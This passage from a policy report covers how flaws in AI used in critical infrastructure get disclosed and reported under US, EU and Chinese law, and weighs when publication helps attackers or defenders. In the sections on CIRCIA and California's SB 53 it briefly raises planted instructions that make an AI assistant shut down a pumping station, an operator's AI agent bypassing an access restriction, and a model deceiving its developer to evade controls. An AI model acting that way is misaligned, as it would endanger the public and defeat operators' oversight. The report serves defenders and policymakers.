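Sector sharing groups, such as Health-ISAC for health care, can reach operators the vendor has lost track of, like a small utility that bought its equipment secondhand. The group needs a version of the warning that it can forward, with a Traffic Light Protocol label, the affected products, the mitigation and a contact for questions. Without the label, the group has to guess how widely it may share the warning. An outside researcher may be unable to post to the members directly, so the vendor, an operator or the government coordinator often has to do it.

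Timing matters more here than when notifying the vendor, because one message can reach a whole industry. It is usually better to wait until there is a mitigation to send, unless attackers are already using the flaw.

### CISA, VINCE and the AI playbook

In the United States, CISA is the main government coordinator for flaws in infrastructure. According to its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program*, the agency collects and validates reports, analyzes them with the vendor, coordinates a mitigation, gives users time to apply it, and then publishes an advisory and a CVE record. The program explicitly covers operational technology and AI.

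Finders submit reports through the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), a platform that CISA sponsors and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute runs. The finder, the vendors and the coordinator can discuss a case there. A finder can stay anonymous by registering with a name and email address that don't identify them, although this limits how much they can take part.

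A coordinator is most useful when several vendors must act together or when one of them won't answer. If a vendor is unresponsive or refuses a reasonable timetable, CISA may publish the flaw as early as 45 days after the first attempt to contact the vendor, with or without a patch. The finder should therefore record the date of each attempt and include it in the report. Longpre and colleagues found that coordinators also want to know whether the finder has already published the flaw or is about to, though few forms include the question.

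Some researchers may worry that a government will keep the flaws they report secret and use them for spying, as the National Security Agency did with the flaw behind EternalBlue. US agencies decide whether to disclose or keep a flaw through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. CISA takes part in that process, but flaws reported through its disclosure program are exempt from it.

CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025) gives a more detailed checklist for AI. The playbook is voluntary and mainly for members of the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, CISA's partnership with industry, but anyone can use it. The checklist covers the model's name, version, task and source, what is known about its training data, and which outside systems it could reach directly. The last item is particularly important in a plant, because the systems a model can reach limit what an injected instruction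 could do. The playbook directs unpublished demonstrations of a flaw to CISA's disclosure channel rather than ordinary email.

The playbook excludes "AI safety topics", such as risks to human life, health, property and the environment, and leaves them to each organization's own procedures. That exclusion is odd for infrastructure. Vendors' policies often exclude hallucinations as well, so neither channel may accept a report of a dangerous failure that involved no attacker. FLARE-AI accepts such reports, but the finder may do better to tell the operator directly, because the operator can change how it uses the system.

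### Gold Eagle

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, directing agencies to create a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities with the voluntary help of AI companies and infrastructure operators. The clearinghouse opened in July as Gold Eagle. The Treasury Department houses it, with support from CISA and the Department of War.

Gold Eagle is for software flaws that AI finds, not flaws in AI models. The order refers to "software vulnerabilities" and the distribution of patches. CISA says the system handles "AI-enabled vulnerability reporting", according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) by the law firm Wiley Rein. Neither phrase clearly covers a weakness that a model learned in training, which may have no patch to distribute. An ordinary bug in the software around a model would presumably qualify if an AI tool found it. CISA tells people to keep using VINCE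 for traditional disclosure, and its program there explicitly mentions AI, so VINCE is the safer choice for a flaw in the model itself.

AI now finds flaws faster than people can sort them, and the White House (2026) argues that Gold Eagle, a shared system, will reduce duplicate scanning and give defenders a prioritized list of what to repair. A senior official told reporters at the launch that government and industry engineers would work on the fixes together, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

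Experts who spoke to Cybersecurity Dive in August were divided over the clearinghouse. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and has long worked on disclosure, saw "real value" in checking reports, removing duplicates and sending fixes to everyone affected, if the government does it well. Dan Lorenc, head of the software security company Chainguard, thought the government had an important role in telling people about flaws and how to respond. But Alex Stamos, security chief at the company Corridor, saw no need for the clearinghouse and would rather restore CISA's staff and partnerships.

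Moussouris had doubts too. She said that CERT/CC, which would handle many of the reports, lacks the money for enough analysts, and that the Treasury lacks the relationships with researchers and vendors that coordination depends on. She also warned that a large store of unpatched flaws would be a valuable target for hackers. The Record reported that, at the launch, officials were still building a way to share information about flaws without leaks.

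These last doubts also concern finders who never use Gold Eagle. Gold Eagle takes in reports through VINCE, so a report on an AI flaw sent there may wait in the same queue and sit in the same database. This gives finders a reason to deal directly with a single vendor that responds well, and to use VINCE only when the case needs a coordinator.

### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

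Companies are more willing to share information about a flaw if they don't expect to be sued for it. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects them from liability when they share "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" under its rules. Shared information is exempt from freedom-of-information requests and keeps its legal privilege, and regulators may not use it for enforcement. The Act also gives some protection from antitrust law, which matters when competitors discuss a common supplier. The American Public Power Association notes that the Act also covers publicly owned utilities. The exemption from state and local disclosure laws may determine whether a citizen can obtain a restricted warning from these utilities.

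The protection depends on what a company shares. Under the Act, information needed to describe a security vulnerability can count as a threat indicator. US law defines such a vulnerability as something that "could enable or facilitate the defeat of a security control". A planted instruction that gets around an access limit probably qualifies. A demand forecast that fails after a blackout doesn't defeat a security control, so a utility that reports the failure probably can't rely on the Act.

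The Act has also lapsed twice. Its ten-year term ended on September 30, 2025, during a government shutdown. According to DWT's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026), Congress revived it on November 12, let it lapse again after January 30, 2026, and renewed it on February 3. That renewal was retroactive to the first expiry, but companies could not have known this when deciding whether to share.

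It is hard to tell how much harm the lapses did. Computer Weekly judged that the first one seemed to have had a limited effect on sharing, while Cybersecurity Dive reported fears among officials and executives that the government was receiving less information. Neither gave figures. A short lapse that everyone expects Congress to end is also weak evidence of what a long one would do.

A stopgap law later moved the expiry date to December 11, 2026. Banks, utilities and other industries want the protections extended through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). On December 8, the House introduced another short-term spending bill that would extend the Act (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*). Without an extension, a company sharing a flaw after December 11 should first check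 whether a contract or another law protects it. The senior official at Gold Eagle's launch called that effort "fundamentally challenged" without the Act.

### The cost of each added recipient

Anyone who learns of a flaw can leak it, perhaps by forwarding an email to the wrong address. CISA and its partners warn that embargoes with many participants are more likely to leak. If each of n recipients has the same independent chance q of leaking during the embargo, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. With an illustrative q of 2%, that chance is about 10% for five recipients and 64% for 50.

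In practice, recipients are not equally careful, and one badly protected mailbox may add more risk than 20 well-run security teams. Still, the formula shows why the decision to go from telling a few engineers to telling a whole industry needs the most thought. It also shows that each new recipient adds less risk as the list grows. The sixth adds about 1.8 percentage points, but the fifty-first adds only about 0.7, because someone else may well have leaked the flaw already.

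Leaving people out is also risky. An operator that has not heard of a flaw won't know to switch off the AI feature, and an attacker may find the flaw independently during the embargo. So a recipient is worth adding if it can prevent more harm than the extra risk of a leak is likely to cause. This will often be true of a utility that runs the affected product, but probably not of a second government office that would only file the report.

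The finder can also reduce the damage from a leak by giving each recipient only what it needs. The developer may need the exact input that causes the failure, while operators usually need only the affected versions and the mitigation. If a warning must go to hundreds of operators, the finder and vendor should prepare a public notice before sending the warning, since they may need to publish the notice the same day.

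## Meeting legal duties to report

Most of the laws that apply to AI in infrastructure require a company only to report a problem privately to an authority, which then decides what the public will learn. People often confuse this duty with a duty to publish, partly because the word "disclosure" covers both. Under these laws, a company can meet its legal deadline without breaking an embargo, although the authority becomes one more recipient that could leak the flaw.

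Most of these duties fall on manufacturers, operators and AI developers, and start with an event such as an attack or a death rather than the discovery of a flaw. An outside researcher who finds a weakness that nobody has exploited usually has no legal duty to report it.

The table compares the main laws as of December 2026. In the EU, the AI Act covers AI systems, the NIS2 directive covers the cybersecurity of essential services, and the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) covers products that contain software. In the United States, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) covers infrastructure operators. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover developers of the most powerful AI models.

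| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | What becomes public | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | A high-risk AI system leads to a death, serious harm, a breach of fundamental rights, or serious and irreversible disruption of infrastructure | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure | National market surveillance authority | Nothing automatically | Formally since August 2, 2026, but it may bind few companies yet |
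| NIS2 | An incident severely disrupts an essential service, or could do so | 24 hours, then 72 hours, then a month | National response team or regulator | Nothing automatically, but authorities can warn the public | Yes, through national laws |
| CRA | An attacker exploits a flaw in a product, or a severe incident affects its security | 24 hours, then 72 hours, then a final report | National response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency | Nothing automatically, but the manufacturer must tell affected users | Yes, since September 11, 2026 |
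| CIRCIA | A substantial cyber incident or a ransom payment | 72 hours; 24 for a ransom | CISA | Anonymous summaries | No |
| SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" involving a frontier model | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | California Office of Emergency Services | Anonymous yearly summaries from 2027 | Yes, since January 1, 2026 |
| RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53 | 72 hours | New York Department of Financial Services | Yearly reports | No, starts January 1, 2027 |

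### Serious incidents under the AI Act

Many of the AI Act's strictest rules apply only to "high-risk" AI, which includes safety components that help run digital infrastructure, road traffic, or supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. Article 73 requires the provider, usually the company that sells the system under its own name, to report serious incidents. The deadline for infrastructure incidents is two days, and Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the law's revision in July 2026 left it unchanged. A provider that doesn't yet have all the facts may send an incomplete report and finish it later.

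The two-day rule covers a disruption only if it is irreversible as well as serious. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives examples such as contaminated water, the loss of specialized equipment that is not readily available, and damage to a substation that would take years to repair. A blackout that ended the next morning would probably not qualify, but a death during it would start the 10-day deadline.

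The draft guidance then exempts most infrastructure AI from this part of the rule. Under Article 73(9), providers that already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws need only report breaches of fundamental rights. The Commission concludes that this covers AI in water, gas, heating, electricity, road traffic and digital infrastructure, since NIS2 and the Critical Entities Resilience Directive already apply to those sectors. In one of its examples, a provider would still have to report software that rations electricity during a shortage and systematically cuts off poorer areas. If the same software failed and blacked out a whole city, the operator would report the failure under the other two laws.

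This reading may go further than the law. Article 73(9) exempts *providers* that have equivalent duties, and a utility that builds its own AI fits that description. A software company that sells AI to the utility may not, because the duty to report a power failure under NIS2 falls on the utility. If the Commission keeps its reading, the authorities could learn that the power failed without hearing from the company best able to explain why the model failed. According to the draft, more guidance will follow on how these laws fit together. Until then, a vendor with a duty under Article 73 would be safer filing a short report within two days than relying on the exemption.

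One advantage of NIS2 for AI failures is that an incident doesn't require an attacker. The directive defines an incident as an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services. A bad forecast that causes a severe power cut could therefore count even if everyone involved acted in good faith.

Article 73(6) also forbids providers, while they are investigating, to alter the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause, unless they have told the authorities first. The draft guidance says this could include changes such as software updates, configuration changes and overwriting training data. A provider that wants to retrain a faulty model quickly should first tell the authorities and keep a copy of the old model.

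Since August 2025, Article 55 has separately required developers of the largest general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". The Commission has published a template for these reports and says that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The AI Office might therefore learn of a control room failure from the developer of the underlying model, even if the equipment vendor has nothing to report under Article 73.

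### Whether Article 73 applies yet

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the July 2026 amendment, postponed the main rules for high-risk AI because the technical standards were late. Those rules now apply from December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, including infrastructure, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 73, which contains the incident-reporting duty, is in a different chapter, so it took effect on August 2, 2026 as planned. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* also describes the delay as limited to Chapter III, and Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including performance monitoring requirement* lists the incident-reporting duty as in force.

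But the postponed chapter contains the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, and until those rules apply, it is hard to say which providers Article 73 binds. Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules begin will also be exempt unless their design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The law is unclear, but probably few infrastructure vendors, if any, have an enforceable duty under Article 73 today.

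The exemption for older systems could last a long time because it depends on when the first unit of a model went on sale. A utility could buy an unchanged 2027 product years later, and its provider would still be exempt. The gap is larger for long-lived infrastructure equipment than for office software.

The amendment also narrowed the definition of a safety component. Software that only assists users, saves money or improves performance no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger people or property. California's outage assistant would probably fall outside the definition if a European grid operator used it. A demand forecast is harder to classify because it may be meant to save money, but a large error could leave a hospital without power.

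### National registers for infrastructure AI

Under the EU AI Act, providers must register most listed high-risk systems in an EU database. Article 49 makes an exception for critical infrastructure AI, which providers must register nationally instead. Article 71 makes the EU database public but has no similar rule for national registers, so each country can presumably decide whether to publish its own.

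There is a good security reason not to publish the list, since it could help an attacker match a known flaw to a particular product. But this also means that someone who finds a flaw in a grid product can't look up where the product is used, and has to rely on the vendor or a regulator to reach the operators. A regulator could reduce this problem by agreeing to forward warnings without revealing who receives them.

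Article 49 also requires a provider to register its system in the public database if the provider concludes that the system poses no significant risk and is therefore exempt from the high-risk rules. The text makes no exception for infrastructure, so on a literal reading the public could look up the less dangerous infrastructure systems but not the more dangerous ones. These registration rules depend on the same postponed definition of high-risk AI, so national registers may stay nearly empty until late 2027.

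### Exploited flaws under the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) comes closest to a general duty to report vulnerabilities. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited flaws and severe security incidents, according to the *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) from ENISA, the EU cybersecurity agency that runs the reporting website. The duty covers older products still in use, so a manufacturer must report an actively exploited flaw even in a controller it sold ten years ago. The CRA doesn't cover medical devices, cars or aircraft because they have their own rules. It also generally doesn't cover hosted AI services sold on their own.

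Under the CRA, a manufacturer must report a vulnerability when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in someone's system without permission. A researcher's test doesn't count. The CRA defines a vulnerability broadly enough to include planted instructions and weaknesses that a model learned in training. If a model fails without an attacker, the manufacturer must report it only if the failure causes a severe security incident.

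For AI, the word "evidence" may matter most, because a planted instruction can look like a normal request and an altered reading can look like sensor noise. One expert told Wilden that most utilities can't reconstruct what their AI read and did. If that is right, manufacturers will have nothing to report about many attacks. To meet this duty honestly, a manufacturer therefore needs good records of its model's inputs and outputs.

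The manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours, more information within 72 hours, and a final report no later than 14 days after a fix or mitigation becomes available. The final deadline suits AI flaws fairly well, because a mitigation, such as an instruction to switch off a feature, can start the 14-day period even if nobody can patch the model.

The CRA also requires the manufacturer to tell affected users, and sometimes all users, about the flaw and what they can do about it. If the manufacturer is too slow, the national response team may inform users itself. From December 11, 2027, manufacturers will also have to publish information about flaws they have fixed, though they may delay if users need time to install the update. That duty begins only when a security update exists. A learned weakness with no patch might never trigger it, so the manufacturer would decide whether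 to publish.

A single attack can require several reports. Addleshaw Goddard notes that many manufacturers also fall under the EU's data protection law, its rules for financial companies, or NIS2, and that these laws have different reporting thresholds and recipients. Manufacturers should work out which reports go where before an incident, because 24 hours is too short to do it afterward.

### CIRCIA and AI failures

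Most US infrastructure companies don't yet have to report incidents to CISA. Congress passed CIRCIA in 2022, but its reporting duties begin only when CISA issues a final rule. CISA missed an October 2025 deadline and sent the rule to the White House on October 1, 2026. The rule was still pending on November 10, when *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that only federal civilian agencies had to report incidents to CISA. Other federal laws already impose reporting duties on some sectors and on publicly traded companies.

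One security executive estimated that about 316,000 organizations would have to comply with CISA's 2024 proposal, according to Poireault (2026), in *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for Sweeping New Cyber Reporting Rules*. Companies would have to keep records of each incident for two years, and CISA could subpoena those that failed to report. The final version may differ. The law firm Wiley Rein's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* says that the text is not public and that nobody outside government knows how much CISA has changed the proposal.

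The rule must stay within the 2022 law's definition of a cyber incident, which is an occurrence that actually jeopardizes information or an information system "without lawful authority". The 2024 proposal would also require a substantial effect, such as a serious impact on the safety of operational systems or a disruption of services.

The law would probably require a report if an outsider planted an instruction that made an AI assistant shut down a pumping station, or if someone tampered with training data and caused serious harm. It would not require one if a demand model failed after a blackout, because nobody acted without authority. It also would not require one for a flaw that nobody had exploited, however dangerous.

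It is less clear whether an operator would have to report an incident in which its own AI agent got around an access restriction and stopped a service. The operator gave the agent permission to use the system, but not to bypass the restriction or stop the service. CISA could address such cases in the final rule or in guidance. Otherwise some operators will report them as security incidents and others will treat them as malfunctions.

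The US approach therefore leaves a gap that NIS2 mostly avoids. If an AI system fails without being attacked and cuts off the water supply, CIRCIA would not require the utility to tell CISA, even though other utilities may use the same product. In that case, a voluntary warning through a sector sharing group would matter more.

### State laws on frontier developers

SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply to a small group of companies. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one whose training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so its reporting duty covers the developers of the largest models but not a typical vendor of grid software. The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

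- someone gains access to a model's internal parameters, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

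A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, for example through a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. An attack on the power grid could reach that level, but a planted instruction that made a model approve the wrong repair at one plant almost certainly would not, even if every copy of the model had the same weakness.

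New York gives developers 72 hours to report, instead of California's 15 days, and can fine them up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A developer that operates in both states will probably work to New York's deadline.

Both laws also require large developers to publish their safety frameworks, which describe how they manage catastrophic risks. The frameworks cover a company's general methods, so a developer can comply fully without telling the public, or the utilities that use its model, about any particular flaw.

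### The danger of a central store

In October 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the CRA, more than 50 security experts signed an open letter against its 24-hour rule for reporting unpatched flaws. They argued that the rule would give dozens of government agencies access to a nearly real-time list of these flaws, which hackers would try to steal and governments might use for spying. They also feared that it would discourage researchers from reporting flaws to vendors. They wanted manufacturers to report only after a mitigation was publicly available, and a ban on using the reports for intelligence or attack.

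The worry about theft has some basis in experience. In January 2024, hackers broke into a CISA system that held security information about chemical plants, including vulnerability assessments. CISA found no evidence that the hackers had taken any data, but it had to warn the plants that they might have. Governments therefore shouldn't assume that the vulnerability reports they collect are safe, even with a national cybersecurity agency.

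AI flaws make the problem worse because they can take so long to fix. If reports arrive at a steady rate r and flaws stay unfixed for an average time T, the database holds about rT unfixed flaws. For example, 20 reports a month and an average repair time of three months would give 60 unfixed flaws, while an average of two years would give 480. A database of AI weaknesses could therefore become much more valuable to a thief than one of ordinary bugs.

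### China's 2021 reporting rule

China provides the best evidence on whether a government will use the flaws that companies report. Since September 2021, makers of network products there have had two days to report a flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, whether or not anyone has exploited it. The same rule forbids sharing unpublished flaws with foreign organizations other than the product's maker.

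In the Atlantic Council's *Sleight of Hand*, Cary and Del Rosso (2023) found that the ministry shared these reports with China's national response team, whose partners included part of the Ministry of State Security, the main civilian intelligence agency. Chinese spies may therefore have been able to learn about flaws that companies had reported so they could be fixed.

It is hard to show that Chinese state hackers have used flaws that companies reported under China's 2021 rule. Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report 2022* argued that these hackers were using more zero-days, flaws with no fix yet, and that this probably reflected the rule's first full year. However, Google's yearly reviews attributed seven exploited zero-days to Chinese state groups in 2022, 12 in 2023 and five in 2024, which is not a steady rise. These counts leave out attacks that nobody detected, and China had capable hackers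 before 2021. Neither Microsoft nor the Atlantic Council traced a particular attack to a flaw reported under the rule.

The Log4Shell case illustrates the rule's effect on coordinated disclosure. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software, and told the software's maintainers, as coordinated disclosure recommends. The ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the government. The suspension gave other Chinese companies reason to tell the ministry early.

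### Safeguards in the European rule

The CRA differs from China's rule in ways that answer part of the objection. Its reporting duty begins only once attackers are exploiting a flaw, so the store should hold far fewer secrets. By then at least one attacker knows about the flaw and most operators don't, so keeping it secret mainly hurts the operators. The CRA also doesn't forbid researchers from telling foreign vendors or colleagues.

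EU legislators kept the 24-hour deadline but limited what manufacturers have to send. The 72-hour report covers general information about the product, the exploit and the flaw, and the manufacturer can say how sensitive it is. Manufacturers give the detailed account in the final report, after a fix or mitigation exists. Someone who stole the early reports would learn which product had a problem, which is useful to an attacker but much less so than a working exploit.

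The law also limits the report's initial recipients to ENISA and one national response team, which normally shares it with its counterparts in other countries where the product is on sale. That team may delay sharing on cybersecurity grounds in exceptional circumstances, and the European Commission adopted detailed conditions for such delays in December 2025. In the most sensitive cases, even ENISA may receive only limited information at first.

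These safeguards depend on people using them well, and the system is still new. The reporting platform was not live in late June, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *ENISA's Single Reporting Platform Was Still Not Live* (2026), and it opened on the day the duty began. ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* says the agency must protect the information it receives, but three months is too short to judge how well it does so. EU legislators did not adopt the ban on intelligence use that the critics wanted. Such a ban would be hard to enforce from outside, but it would give officials a clear rule and manufacturers a stronger reason to report candidly.

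On balance, the objection is strong against a rule like China's, which collects every flaw, and weaker against one that covers only flaws that attackers are already exploiting. It would become stronger if legislators extended the CRA to unexploited AI flaws, because many of those would stay in the store for years.

A manufacturer can reduce the risk under any of these laws by sending only what the law requires at each stage. It can omit the exact input that causes the failure from an early report, unless the authority asks for it and can explain how it will keep the input secure.

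## Estimating whether publication helps attackers or defenders more

Most reporting laws let the vendor and the finder decide whether to publicly disclose a flaw that nobody has exploited yet. To decide well, they need to estimate how much disclosure would help attackers and how much it would help defenders. Nearly all the evidence on these effects comes from ordinary software, so they need to adjust it somewhat before applying it to the AI in a water plant.

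### Swire's model

In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), the law professor Peter Swire tries to reconcile two slogans. Programmers say that there is no security through obscurity, while a famous Second World War slogan warned that loose lips sink ships. Swire thinks each is right under different conditions, which depend on how much disclosure helps each side:

| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
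|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain: disclosure changes little | Open source: publish |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military: keep it secret | Information sharing: tell trusted defenders |

Whether attackers can try again largely determines how much disclosure helps them. In an earlier draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), Swire gives the example of a pit hidden under leaves. The pit may well catch the first trespasser, but anyone who survives can tell others where it is. Secrecy therefore works best against a first attack and poorly against easily repeated ones. Hackers can attack firewalls, mass-market software and encryption many times, so secrecy does little to protect them. A defender can regain some of the advantage by moving the pits between attacks.

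Secrecy protects some infrastructure systems better than others. An attacker can't easily rehearse on a working substation, because a failed attempt may set off an alarm or break something, and this favors secrecy. But if thousands of plants use the same controller, the attacker can buy one and practice on it. Secrecy about a mass-produced product therefore protects much less than secrecy about how one plant has set up its fault detector. It protects even less when the target is an AI assistant that takes questions from the public, since anyone can probe it all day at almost no cost.

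Swire concludes that secrecy suits defenders who can identify their own people and order them to act, as an army can. Disclosure helps more when an organization has many outside users, cannot reach only the friendly ones and cannot make them install a fix. Infrastructure is somewhere in between. Regulators know the large utilities, and sector sharing groups can warn many operators privately, but some small operators will hear of a flaw only if someone publishes it. Most AI flaws in infrastructure probably belong in Swire's information-sharing category, with a limited public notice for the operators that private channels miss.

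Swire ranks each effect only as high or low, and even that can be difficult. *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), a post on the security specialist Adam Shostack's blog, praises the model but questions how well anyone can estimate what attackers learn from each attack. It also distinguishes between public, restricted (such as the sector sharing groups) and underground markets for information. If a flaw is common knowledge underground but unknown to most operators, publication would mainly help the operators.

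Whoever makes the estimate may also have an incentive to bias it. Swire argued in 2001 that government agencies and companies with monopoly power tend to keep more secret than is good for society. Many utilities are local monopolies and some are also public bodies, so their estimates of the danger of publication deserve some skepticism.

### Shevlane and Dafoe on AI

In 2019 OpenAI delayed the full release of its language model GPT-2, partly because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news. OpenAI and its critics borrowed arguments from the debate over disclosing software vulnerabilities. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warn that those arguments may not apply to AI.

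Publishing a software vulnerability usually helps defenders more than attackers. A vendor can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and users get it over the internet. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves, so they learn less from publication than it might seem.

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI research often helps people exploit social habits, which are much harder to fix than software flaws. For example, criminals used artificial speech to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone, and no patch can stop employees from trusting a familiar voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication harms security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in software.

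This conclusion doesn't transfer directly to infrastructure, because they were writing about research that helps people misuse AI, while a flaw in a grid operator's forecasting model is a weakness in the defender's own equipment. Their questions about whether an effective fix exists, and how hard it is to get the fix to everyone who needs it, still apply.

One of their examples is a computer security researcher who in 2003 published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. He acknowledged that there was no simple and fully effective countermeasure short of replacing the master-key system. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. An installed controller in an old plant is more like those locks than like a website, since someone may have to visit each one to change it. But the operator can often switch off an AI feature and carry on by hand. If that works, publication is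 much safer. If the plant can no longer run without the AI, the comparison with locks holds.

Shevlane and Dafoe also ask which attackers would benefit. Some are too unskilled to use a published flaw, and others are skilled enough to find it on their own. Publication most helps attackers between these two groups, in what they call a "Goldilocks zone" of capability. Ready-made exploit code brings less skilled attackers into the zone. AI tools shift both ends of the zone because they help people exploit a flaw from a vague notice and find flaws without one.

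Shevlane and Dafoe would disregard the common argument that somebody else will soon publish anyway, because everyone in a field could use it as an excuse. They suggest asking what decision one would want everyone in the field to make. However, the chance that attackers will find the flaw themselves does count.

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose that each month an unprotected site has a roughly constant chance of being attacked, at rate a, and of receiving a mitigation, at rate m. If the two are independent, the chance that neither has happened by month t is e^(−(a+m)t). The chance that the attack comes first is then

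∫₀^∞ a·e^(−(a+m)t) dt = a/(a+m).

Only the ratio of the two rates matters. Publication therefore helps only if it raises m by a larger factor than a. All the rates in this table are invented:

| Choice | Attack rate a | Mitigation rate m | Chance of attack before protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0.02 | 0.03 | 40% |
| Full publication, slow plant maintenance | 0.20 | 0.06 | 77% |
| Notice with mitigations only | 0.03 | 0.06 | 33% |
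| Silence, with AI-aided rediscovery | 0.10 | 0.03 | 77% |
| Notice with mitigations only, with AI-aided rediscovery | 0.11 | 0.06 | 65% |

"Silence" here means only that there is no public notice. Some sites still become safe because they replace the equipment or hear of the flaw privately.

In the example, full publication doubles the speed of mitigation but makes attacks ten times as frequent. It would do as well as not publishing only if it also made mitigation ten times as fast, cutting the average wait from 33 months to a little over three. Operators of ordinary office software might be able to mitigate that quickly, but many plant operators could not.

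The notice does better because it tells operators what to do while revealing little that attackers can use. Its advantage over silence is small, though, and depends on how well the writer leaves out hints that would help attackers. The advantage would disappear if the notice raised the attack rate to 0.04, double the rate under silence.

The more likely attackers are to rediscover a flaw with AI, the riskier silence becomes, and the more a notice can reveal while still being better than silence. If the attack rate under silence is already 0.10, the notice can raise it to almost 0.20 before it does more harm than good. The gap between full publication and silence also narrows. If full publication still added 0.18 to the attack rate, the chance of an attack before protection would be 82%, only about five points higher than under silence. The notice would still be the best of the three options.

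The result also depends on how far ahead one looks. The chance of an attack within T months is

a/(a+m) × (1 − e^(−(a+m)T)).

Without AI-aided rediscovery, the chance of an attack in the first year is 18% under silence and 22% after the notice. The notice is worse at first because it encourages some attackers immediately, while its benefit builds slowly. It becomes the better option only after about two and a half years, or about five and a half months with AI-aided rediscovery. A flaw in equipment that every operator will scrap next year may therefore be a good candidate for silence, and the same point affects the choice of deadline.

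### What the calculation leaves out

In practice, the rates of attack and repair vary over time. Attacks tend to surge after publication and then fade, and plants tend to install fixes during planned shutdowns. A notice published just before a shutdown could therefore do much more good than the same notice published just after one.

Attacks on different sites aren't independent either, because one attacker with a working tool can strike many sites in a week. Several power plants failing at once is far worse than the same number failing over a year. The formula also gives every attack equal weight, whether it spoils a forecast or cuts off a hospital. It treats mitigation as fully effective and without drawbacks, although switching off an AI feature may leave operators with more work and make other mistakes more likely.

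Another omission is that an attacker may not need the flaw at all. Since at least March 2026, a group that US agencies believe is linked to Iran has attacked controllers in government facilities, water systems and the energy sector. According to Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026), the attackers connected to exposed controllers with the vendor's own configuration software, copied project files and altered the data on operators' screens. Keeping an AI flaw secret does little to protect a plant that attackers can enter this easily. As the article's title suggests, many intruders are held back instead by not knowing enough about industrial processes to do serious damage. A published account of how a plant responds to a bad reading could therefore help an attacker more than the flaw itself.

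The formula also covers only the present flaw. Publication can help buyers ask better questions and push vendors to design better products, and these benefits may last long after every affected site is safe.

### Attacks after disclosure

Researchers have measured how attacks on ordinary software change after disclosure, though the best studies are old. In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (2006), Arora, Nandkumar and Telang used 14 honeypots, which are decoy computers with no legitimate users, so any traffic to them is suspicious. They checked traffic from nine periods between November 2002 and December 2003 for attacks on 328 known flaws and found attacks on only 44.

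In a comparison of flaws before and after publication, with still-secret flaws as a control group, publication added about 0.74 attacks per computer per day. A different statistical method gave an increase of only 0.11. Both estimates show an increase, but they differ too much for either number to be used in a calculation. The estimates for patches are even less stable. In one comparison, a patch for an already public flaw reduced attacks by 0.48 a day, while another method showed an increase of 0.17.

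When a flaw became public without a patch, the first attack came after 40 days on average, compared with 16 days when there was a patch. Arora and colleagues suggest that attackers study the patch to learn what it repairs. If so, a vendor that releases a fix without announcing the flaw still discloses part of it, and the plants that install the fix last are most at risk.

The honeypots also recorded attacks on some flaws at least two months before anyone published them, and in one case more than a year before. But honeypots can't detect an attack aimed at a particular company, which is the kind a power utility may fear most.

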